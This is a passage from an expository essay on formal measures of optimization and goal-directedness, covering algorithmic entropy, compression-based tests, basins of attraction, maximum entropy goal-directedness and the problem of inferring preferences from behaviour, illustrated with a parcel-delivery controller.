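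The two measures differ if the machine secretly follows the digits of the square root of 2, written in base eight. An observer who doesn't notice the pattern will still put the entropy at 3,000 bits. The algorithmic entropy is far lower whether or not anybody has noticed, because a short program can calculate the digits. An earlier proposal by the physicist Wojciech Zurek, which appears in *Lecture Notes on Algorithmic Information Theory* (2025), combines the two kinds of entropy by adding the information the observer is still missing to the algorithmic information in the data they already have. Ebtekar and Hutter prefer to fix the division into states in advance, so that the entropy doesn't depend on what anyone has measured.

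Somebody still has to choose that division. Suppose the parcels at depot 1 land on random shelves and the observer lists each parcel's shelf. Bringing all thousand parcels to depot 1 then raises the algorithmic entropy from about 3,500 bits to about 4,000, just as it raised the ordinary entropy. Somebody also has to choose how to write states as strings and which computer to use.

Ebtekar and Hutter argue that the choice of computer hardly matters in physics. A state's complexity can differ between two computers by at most the length of a program that translates between them. Even if that program took up 12 gigabytes, far more than any they know of, the difference would be less than 10⁻¹² joules per kelvin, which is negligible for any object large enough to see. But 12 gigabytes is about 100 billion bits. Even a one-kilobyte translator is 8,000 bits long, more than the entire list of parcels.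 The argument therefore works for steam engines, but it does little to support a claim that a designer achieved 20 bits of optimization.

Nobody can calculate K(x) in general, either. Any program that prints x shows that K(x) is at most that program's length, but there is generally no way to prove that no much shorter program exists. If a computer could prove that complicated states have no short program, a short program could search for the first state with a proven complexity of, say, a billion bits and print it. That state would then have a short program, which is a contradiction. So an observer can show that the parcels ended up in a simple arrangement, but can't prove that any particular starting arrangement was complicated. They can only show that most arrangements from a given distribution are complicated, which again requires assuming a distribution.

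Ebtekar and Hutter see an advantage in algorithmic entropy being uncomputable. They argue that if we could compute entropy and bound it from below, a short program could generate a high-entropy state and use it to erase an existing copy without increasing entropy elsewhere, so no second law could hold. Algorithmic entropy obeys a version of the second law, with only small and rare exceptions, so any substantial reduction in it must also be local.

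For Daniel C, the main benefit is a better account of the resources optimization requires. If the parcels follow the digits of the square root of 2, a controller that detects the pattern needs to store only a short program, not 3,000 bits. It can similarly compress waste before releasing it as heat, as long as the pattern hasn't yet been lost. These facts about the resources available for steering are the same whatever the controller is steering toward.

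Some people in agent foundations hope to go further and say that a system is objectively being optimized when its Kolmogorov complexity falls. By this measure, rain washing the ink out of a notebook would be optimization, and writing a novel in it would be the opposite. For the thousand parcels, the shortest programs that describe "all in depot 1" and "all in depot 5" are almost the same length, so the two reliable controllers tie again.

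The measure does worse if each parcel has its own address. When the addresses form a random list, delivering every parcel correctly replaces one 3,000-bit arrangement with another, so the complexity does not fall. Including the address labels in the description helps, because after a perfect delivery every parcel's location can be read from its label, and the total falls from 6,000 bits to about 3,000. But a controller that takes every parcel one stop past its address achieves the same reduction, to within the few bits needed to describe the one-stop shift.

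## Can the goal be inferred from behaviour?

The two reliable controllers score the same on every measure that leaves out the target, yet anyone who watched each of them deliver twenty parcels could say which depot it served. Such an observer infers the target from the controller's behaviour instead of choosing it beforehand. Researchers have tried to turn this into a method by penalizing each target an observer proposes, disturbing a system to see where it returns, or searching for the goal that best predicts its decisions.

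### Charging for the target

In *Measuring Optimization Power*, Yudkowsky borrows a test from data compression. Suppose one person has to tell another what happened, using as few bits as possible. The sender can begin by stating what some mind wants and how powerful it is, so that the receiver expects some events more than others. Treating the system as an optimizer is useful only if this makes the whole message shorter, including the statement about the mind.

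In Yudkowsky's example, somebody flips a coin 30 times. There are 2^30 possible sequences, about a billion, so reporting one of them takes 30 bits. Even if the sequence has no pattern, an observer can claim that a mind wanted exactly that sequence and credit it with 30 bits of optimization power. But describing the goal also takes about 30 bits, because the only way to specify a sequence with no pattern is to list every flip. Explaining the sequence as a mind's goal therefore takes slightly more bits than just reporting it, because the explanation must also mention the mind.

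If all 30 flips land heads, the goal "all heads" might take 5 bits to name, and the receiver then needs no further information. The message is 25 bits shorter. In general,

net saving = log2(1/p0(G)) − cost of naming G

When the mind succeeds only partly, the sender must also state how well it did. Suppose it takes 5 bits to state the goal "as many heads as possible" and another 5 to state the number of heads, from 0 to 30. Of the 2^30 possible sequences, 174,437 have at least 25 heads, so 25 heads represents 12.6 bits of optimization power. Subtracting the 10 bits used to state the goal and the result, the sender saves 2.6 bits. With 22 heads, the optimization power is only 6.95 bits, so the message gets longer, even though 30 fair coin flips would produce at least 22 heads less than 1% of the time.

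The test rarely gives a false positive if the sender and receiver agree on their code before the flips. Short messages are as rare as short programs, so the probability that flips of a fair coin give a saving of *k* bits or more is at most 1 in 2^k. "All heads" saves 25 bits, and the probability of a saving that large is at most about 1 in 34 million.

The bits needed to name the goal matter less as evidence accumulates. If every parcel goes to the same one of eight depots, the first again proves nothing, because the 3 bits it saves are needed to name the depot. After 20 parcels, the sender has saved 57 bits, minus those needed to mention a controller. Yudkowsky calls this making an "epistemic profit". An observer uses some evidence to infer that an optimizer exists, some to infer its goal and some to infer how powerful it is, and the resulting predictions must save more bits than those inferences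 used. The message also identifies the controller's target depot, which an entropy reduction of 3 bits does not.

Altair's essay on detecting optimization, *Draft*, gives a reason to expect short goals. An optimizer is part of the world it changes, so if it stores its goal inside itself, the goal must be much smaller than a description of the whole world.

A trick coin that always lands heads also passes the message test, but nobody needs to say that it *wants* to land heads, because "the coin always comes up heads" is just as short. Yudkowsky therefore adds a second condition, that no better description leaves out optimization. Goals are useful when an observer can predict the result but not the steps. If roadworks close different streets every day, we may not know which way a driver will turn but still be sure that the parcel will reach depot 1. We can predict each movement of a conveyor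 belt, so describing it as having a goal adds nothing. Whether something meets this condition depends on the observer. Yudkowsky points out that a sufficiently powerful mind could predict people as we predict machinery, and would not need to mention their goals.

A proposal from an online discussion turns this comparison with a mechanical account into a number, which it calls goal-directed intelligence:

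g = complexity of the simplest policy that does at least as well − complexity of the goal and beliefs

We use whichever goal and beliefs make g largest. For example, the rules of chess and the aim of checkmate fit on a page, but any program that plays like a grandmaster is much longer or does a lot of calculation. A program that tries every plan can be short, so one version of the measure counts computing time and memory as well as program length.

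One participant objected that any policy has a utility function that rewards exactly that policy. The proposer replied that such a function is about as complicated as the policy, so g is about zero. The trick coin also scores about zero, as it should. But so does the controller that always delivers to depot 5, because "depot 5" is about equally long whether written as a goal or as an instruction. The measure detects goals that are easy to state and hard to achieve, so it misses much reliable steering that has no such goal.

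### Watching where a system returns

If someone moves a parcel to the wrong depot halfway through its journey, one reliable controller will still get it to depot 1 and the other will still get it to depot 5. An observer can therefore infer both targets without reading the label.

A 2020 definition treats this kind of recovery as the defining feature of optimization. An *optimizing system* tends to move into a small set of target configurations from anywhere in a larger set, its *basin of attraction*, even if something disturbs it on the way. The definition requires neither a ranking of outcomes nor a separate optimizer. For example, a tree that loses a branch keeps growing towards its full size, though no single part of the tree controls its growth.

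One example of an optimizing system is a program that calculates the square root of 2 by repeatedly adjusting a guess, x, to make (x² − 2)² smaller. If somebody changes the guess while it runs, the program corrects the error and still arrives at 1.414. A change to a small negative guess, however, would lead it to −1.414, which lies in a different basin. Another example is a team of builders in a sealed chamber with materials and a plan. If somebody removes a wall overnight, the builders put it back in the morning. Billiard balls in motion are not an optimizing system, because moving one of them changes where they all come to rest. A satellite is not one either, because it stays in its new orbit after a push.

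The definition also excludes a capped bottle of water. The cap keeps the water in a small region, but the water started there, so the target set is no smaller than the basin. The bottle also has no way to return a drop that gets outside.

Readers soon found systems that seem to fit the definition without having a goal. A metal bar that is hot at one end and cold at the other settles at a uniform temperature, and does so again after someone holds a flame to it. The original essay gives a possible answer when discussing the universe as a whole, which is that nearly all arrangements of atoms are close to equilibrium, so equilibrium is not a small target. But this works only if we count arrangements of atoms. If we count temperature patterns, "the same temperature everywhere" is a tiny target and the bar qualifies. Counting arrangements of atoms would also exclude a mushroom growing in a sealed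 box, because it ends up with more possible arrangements than it started with. As with entropy reduction, the result depends on how the observer lists the states, and adding dummy variables that always reset to zero can make the basin look as large as anyone likes.

Another reader asked whether putting a huge black hole in the middle of a galaxy would make the galaxy a system that optimizes for having one there. The arrangement would survive many disturbances, but "goal" seems the wrong word for it.

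Dovetail accepts this consequence in *Defining optimization*. In dynamical systems theory, an *attractor* is a set of states that nearby states move towards. Dovetail is willing to call systems with attractors optimizers, though it considers agents the more interesting kind. It also notes that some systems spread over their whole state space if they run for long enough, so optimization may be only a temporary property of their path.

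One way to pick out the more interesting systems is by how easily someone could change their target. Turning a dial gives a thermostat a new target temperature, and altering a few memory cells can make a robot carry a vase to a different room, but making a ball roll to a different place requires reshaping the valley.

The definition also misses some goals. A person who wants to travel as fast as possible has no target configurations, because at any speed they would rather go faster. The reader who raised this case suggested using a utility function instead of a target set. But we would then have to infer the utility function from the dynamics, and a car's engine noise and fuel consumption rise with its speed. To find out which of these the driver wants, we would have to vary them separately, for example by offering a quieter engine. Another machine guards a chess position for as long as it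 can but stops guarding it once somebody moves a piece. It never restores the position, so its basin is no larger than the target. A program that solves an equation in a single algebraic step has no intermediate guess to disturb.

### Searching for the goal that predicts best

The philosopher Daniel Dennett holds that we are justified in attributing goals to a system when doing so helps us predict it. He calls treating systems this way the *intentional stance*. In *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024) turn this idea into a measure called *maximum entropy goal-directedness*, or MEG. It measures how much better we can predict a system's decisions by assuming that it pursues a given utility function than by guessing at random.

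Making predictions from a utility function requires some assumption about competence, because poor decision-makers can have goals too. For each level of expected utility that the system could achieve, MacDermott and colleagues take the most random policy that achieves it. This adds no assumptions beyond the goal and the level of success. For a single decision, the result is a softmax:

m(a|x) is proportional to 2^(β × E[u|a,x])

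Here x is the situation, a is the action, and β, which sets the scale of the utilities, measures competence. At β = 0 the choice is random. With n available actions,

MEG = max over β of the average of log2(m(a|x) / (1/n))

where the average is over the system's actual decisions. For a series of decisions, the model takes account of the later rewards that each action makes possible, and the scores for the decisions add up.

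In their example, a mouse in a corridor sees cheese on its left or its right and walks towards it 80 percent of the time. The softmax that predicts this mouse best also goes towards the cheese 80 percent of the time, so

MEG = 0.8 × log2(0.8/0.5) + 0.2 × log2(0.2/0.5) = 0.28 bits

A mouse that always goes towards the cheese scores 1 bit, the maximum for one choice between two directions. Doubling the utilities doesn't change a mouse's score, because the β that best fits its behaviour halves. If β were fixed at 1 in the paper's natural units, doubling the utilities would raise the score of the mouse that always goes towards the cheese from 0.82 to 0.97 bits.

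If we don't know the goal, we can calculate MEG for every utility function in some class and take the highest score. The observer still chooses which variables the utilities may depend on. The table shows the results, in bits, for controllers on the ring road. Each starting depot is equally likely, and the controller can send a parcel zero to seven stops.

| What the controller does | Goal given as depot 1 | Search over utilities for the final depot | What the search finds |
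|---|---|---|---|
| Always delivers to depot 1 | 3.00 | 3.00 | Depot 1 |
| Always delivers to depot 5 | 0.19 | 3.00 | Depot 5 |
| Follows the sloppy courier's pattern | 0.60 | 1.00 | Depot 1, then 2, 3 and 4 |
| Swaps parcels between neighbouring depots | 0 | 0 | No goal |

The scores from the search equal the entropy reductions. The scores for a target chosen in hindsight did too when the default was uniform. But the search also identifies the target, which was missing before.

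The scores for a given goal match Garrabrant's measure, except that always delivering to depot 5 scores 0.19 instead of −0.19. MEG measures how unlikely the performance is to be an accident, so avoiding a goal scores the same as pursuing it equally reliably. For example, a mouse that always runs away from cheese scores 1 bit. MacDermott and colleagues mention that one could make the score negative whenever a policy does worse than random choice.

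They tested the measure on a simulated four-by-ten grid with a cliff along the top edge and a wind that sometimes blew the agent towards it. MEG fell towards zero as they replaced more of an optimal agent's moves with random ones. In a second experiment, they enlarged the goal from one square to a region that ran up to four squares along two edges. The score for the true goal fell because more policies now did well at it, so doing well was weaker evidence that the agent was pursuing it. The agent always went for the nearest goal squares, and a utility function that rewarded only those squares predicted its moves better. The score from the search therefore stayed higher. This shows that the search can select a narrower goal than the one the agent was optimizing.

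MEG can also fail to distinguish means from ends. MacDermott and colleagues prove that if decisions affect a final goal only through some intermediate variable, MEG towards that variable is at least as high as MEG towards the final goal. For example, if a controller affects customers' satisfaction only through where their parcels end up, its MEG towards the parcels' locations is at least as high as its MEG towards satisfaction. This helps an observer who cannot wait to see distant consequences, but a high score doesn't identify the controller's final goal.

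The choice of variables can determine the result. If the utilities can depend on the system's actions as well as the situation, every deterministic policy gets the highest possible score, including the controller that swaps parcels. If the observer leaves out the variable that matters, a strongly goal-directed system can score close to zero. MacDermott and colleagues therefore describe MEG as the evidence that a set of variables provides for a goal, so a low score doesn't show that there is no goal. Calculating MEG also requires running other policies in the same environment and may be impractical for large problems.

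A system can score low because it is unable to reach a goal or because it is indifferent to it. *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models* (2025) compares a model's performance with how well it would do if it fully used its measured abilities. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) adds tests of internal representations.

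In *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, Rajcic and Søgaard (2025) argue that no such measure can be objective. They imagine a mouse in a maze that contains no cheese. Wandering at random is then as good a way to get cheese as any other, so every mouse gets the same score, however much it wants cheese. In another case, a black hole replaces the cheese, and the mouse falls into it whichever way it goes. MEG gives zero in both cases if utility depends only on whether the mouse gets the cheese or reaches the black hole. That seems right for a measure of evidence, because these mice have had no chance to show what they want.

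Their objection about detail is harder to answer. A mouse that runs to the cheese might want that piece of cheese, any cheese, or just to stop being hungry. A goal with one more condition added often fits the observed behaviour equally well. Always delivering parcels to depot 1 fits the goals "depot 1", "the depot nearest the recipient" and "any depot with a red door". An experimenter could close depot 1 or repaint its door and see where the parcels go. Each experiment rules out some goals, but there are always others that fit all the results so far. Rajcic and Søgaard add that the calculations quickly become intractable when several agents reason about each other, as when one mouse must decide whether another is bluffing.

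### Goals, beliefs and mistakes

So far we have assumed that the controller knows which depot is which. If it doesn't, and it always delivers to depot 5, its goal could be to deliver there, or it could be to deliver to depot 1, which it mistakes depot 5 for. McGregor, timorl and Virgo (2024), in *Formalising the intentional stance 1*, study the case where an observer may attribute any combination of goal and beliefs to a system. In their framework, a system behaves as if it were trying to make some event happen at least once in the world it believes it is in.

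They prove that every system has an interpretation of this kind, though it may be a trivial one. For any deterministic behaviour, there is even an interpretation under which that behaviour is the only optimal one. The observer can say that the system believes it must do exactly what it does, or lose all hope of success. Random behaviour can't be uniquely optimal in this framework, because a random policy is a mixture of deterministic ones that would do equally well. (Limits on memory can change this. A driver who cannot remember which junctions they have passed may do best by turning off at random.)

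McGregor and colleagues also show how actions can give a misleading picture of beliefs. Suppose a woman has posted a key to a friend and thinks it 90 percent likely that it has arrived. She can't check, so she spends the afternoon taking a spare key across town, which helps only if the first one got lost. She ignores the likelier case because nothing she does would matter in it, but an observer might conclude that she believes the key got lost. Similarly, the beliefs we can consistently attribute to an optimal system may update as if the system always learned that it had not yet succeeded.

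They don't yet have a way to say which interpretation is better. They doubt that it would often help to explain behaviour by a belief that only this exact behaviour can succeed, and they suspect that a ranking of interpretations will have to account for limited thinking ability.

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, consider the case where the agent's rationality is unknown, rather than its beliefs. They split behaviour into a *reward function*, which represents what the agent wants, and a *planner*, which maps any reward function to a policy. The planner includes all the agent's skill, biases and mistakes. Their first theorem is that for any behaviour and any reward function, some planner produces that behaviour from that reward function. The proof takes one line, since a planner can produce the same behaviour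 for every reward function.

For the controller that always delivers to depot 5, the possibilities include:

- It wants parcels at depot 5 and is competent.
- It wants parcels at depot 1 and always sends them four stops too far.
- It wants parcels anywhere but depot 5 and does the worst it can.
- It wants nothing and delivers to depot 5 regardless.

Watching an agent in many environments can reveal its goal if the agent is always optimal. Without that assumption, more observation does not settle the goal, because a planner can produce any behaviour in any environment. MEG has the same problem, since a positive β with one utility function makes the same predictions as a negative β with the opposite one. The search can identify depot 5 as special, but we have to assume that the controller is trying to reach it rather than avoid it.

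The four descriptions also make the same predictions, so choosing between them is unnecessary for predicting where the next parcel will go, but it matters to anyone who wants to help. A mechanic who thinks the controller is competent will leave it alone, while one who thinks it sends parcels too far will try to repair it. Armstrong and Mindermann use an earlier result to show that, whatever policy a helper follows, some reward function that fits the observed behaviour makes the helper's loss at least half the largest loss possible.

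### What simplicity can repair

Charging for complexity worked for the coin flips, where naming a jumbled target cost as much as it saved. One might hope that it would also rule out strange combinations of planner and reward. Armstrong and Mindermann's main result is that it doesn't. They measure simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity, K. Running the planner on the reward function gives the behaviour, so

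K(behaviour) ≤ K(planner, reward) + a few bits

This holds for every pair that fits, including the true one. Now build a trivial pair directly from the behaviour, such as a reward for doing exactly what the agent does and a planner that grabs the largest immediate reward:

K(trivial pair) ≤ K(behaviour) + a few bits

So the trivial pair is at most slightly more complex than the true one, and no pair is much simpler than the trivial pair. Reversing the goal also adds only a few bits. If an agent pursues a reward R through a planner p, its behaviour can be explained equally well by saying that it wants the opposite of R and plans in the opposite way to p.

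"A few bits" depends on the programming language. Someone could design a language in which the true pair had a one-character name, but Armstrong and Mindermann assume a reasonable language, in which steps like reversing a sign take little code.

Armstrong and Mindermann also argue, less formally, that the true pair for a human is much more complicated than the trivial ones. In one experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods. A full account of human planning would have to specify how strong this effect is and why it seems to be stronger for chocolate than for wine. It would also have to settle what counts as a mistake, which people and cultures disagree about. They offer this claim about complexity only as a conjecture, and the problem of the reversed goal doesn't depend on it.

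The two results about simplicity are compatible because simplicity can be used to identify a pattern in behaviour without establishing whether that pattern is the goal. In the coin example, simplicity favours a short description of the flips over a long one. But it barely distinguishes "the coin wants heads and gets them" from "the coin wants tails and always fails", since both describe 30 heads and are almost equally short.

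Goal-directed intelligence rules out the trivial reward because that reward is as complicated as the behaviour. It also rules out reversed goals, but only because it assumes that the policy performs well on its goal. The researcher who proposed the measure conjectured, contrary to Armstrong's view, that highly intelligent policies would have well-defined goals and beliefs, but later doubted the formal version of the conjecture.

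People often agree about each other's goals. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share assumptions about rationality that they didn't get from observation alone. One common assumption, a softmax with a positive β, is that people choose better options more often but make random errors. This works well when mistakes are random. But if a commuter turns the wrong way out of the same station every morning, an observer who assumes random errors will infer that the commuter likes the detour.

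Evidence from inside a system can help. Altair suggests checking whether a system contains an explicit criterion, sensors, and actuators that respond to both. If the delivery controller's memory contains the address "depot 1" and a faulty list of road distances, the theory that it sends parcels too far becomes much more plausible. That conclusion still assumes that the controller is trying to reach the stored address rather than, say, avoid it, but engineers can check this by changing the address and observing the effect.

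### Choosing a frame

Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025), in *Agency Is Frame-Dependent*, argue that whether a system has a goal depends on the observer's prior choices. They use an account in which an agent has a boundary, is the source of its own actions, has a goal, and adapts its behaviour to pursue that goal. They argue that an observer must choose a standard for each of these four conditions before judging whether a system meets it, and they call the four choices together a *reference frame*.

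The most familiar case is the boundary between an agent and its surroundings. When someone feels their way with a stick, we could count the stick as part of the person or as part of the surroundings, and the same choice arose with the delivery van and its driver. For goals, Abel and colleagues point out that a rock could have the goal of rolling downhill, or of convincing everybody that it is a rock. A reward function that is zero everywhere fits any behaviour, since it makes every action equally good. An observer needs a further principle, such as a preference for simple goals or for useful predictions, to set such goals aside as meaningless.

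This is a philosophical argument, and Abel and colleagues leave a formal definition of reference frames and a proof for later work. They also call the choice of frame arbitrary, which seems too strong. A car's speed also depends on a frame of reference, but once we measure it relative to the road, we can't choose the answer. Similarly, if an observer of the ring road wants to explain where parcels end up and assumes that the controller is competent, the deliveries show that its target is depot 5. Some frames also have more predictive power than others, and Abel and colleagues suggest that this could guide the choice.

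More than one goal may still predict the same behaviour. Another of their examples is a broken thermostat whose output is stuck at 20°C. Opening a window in winter exposes the fault if the thermostat's goal is to keep the room at 20°C, because the room cools and the output does not change. But if its goal is to send the signal "20", it succeeds at any room temperature. Both descriptions predict the same signal, and people reject the second because they know what thermostats are for.
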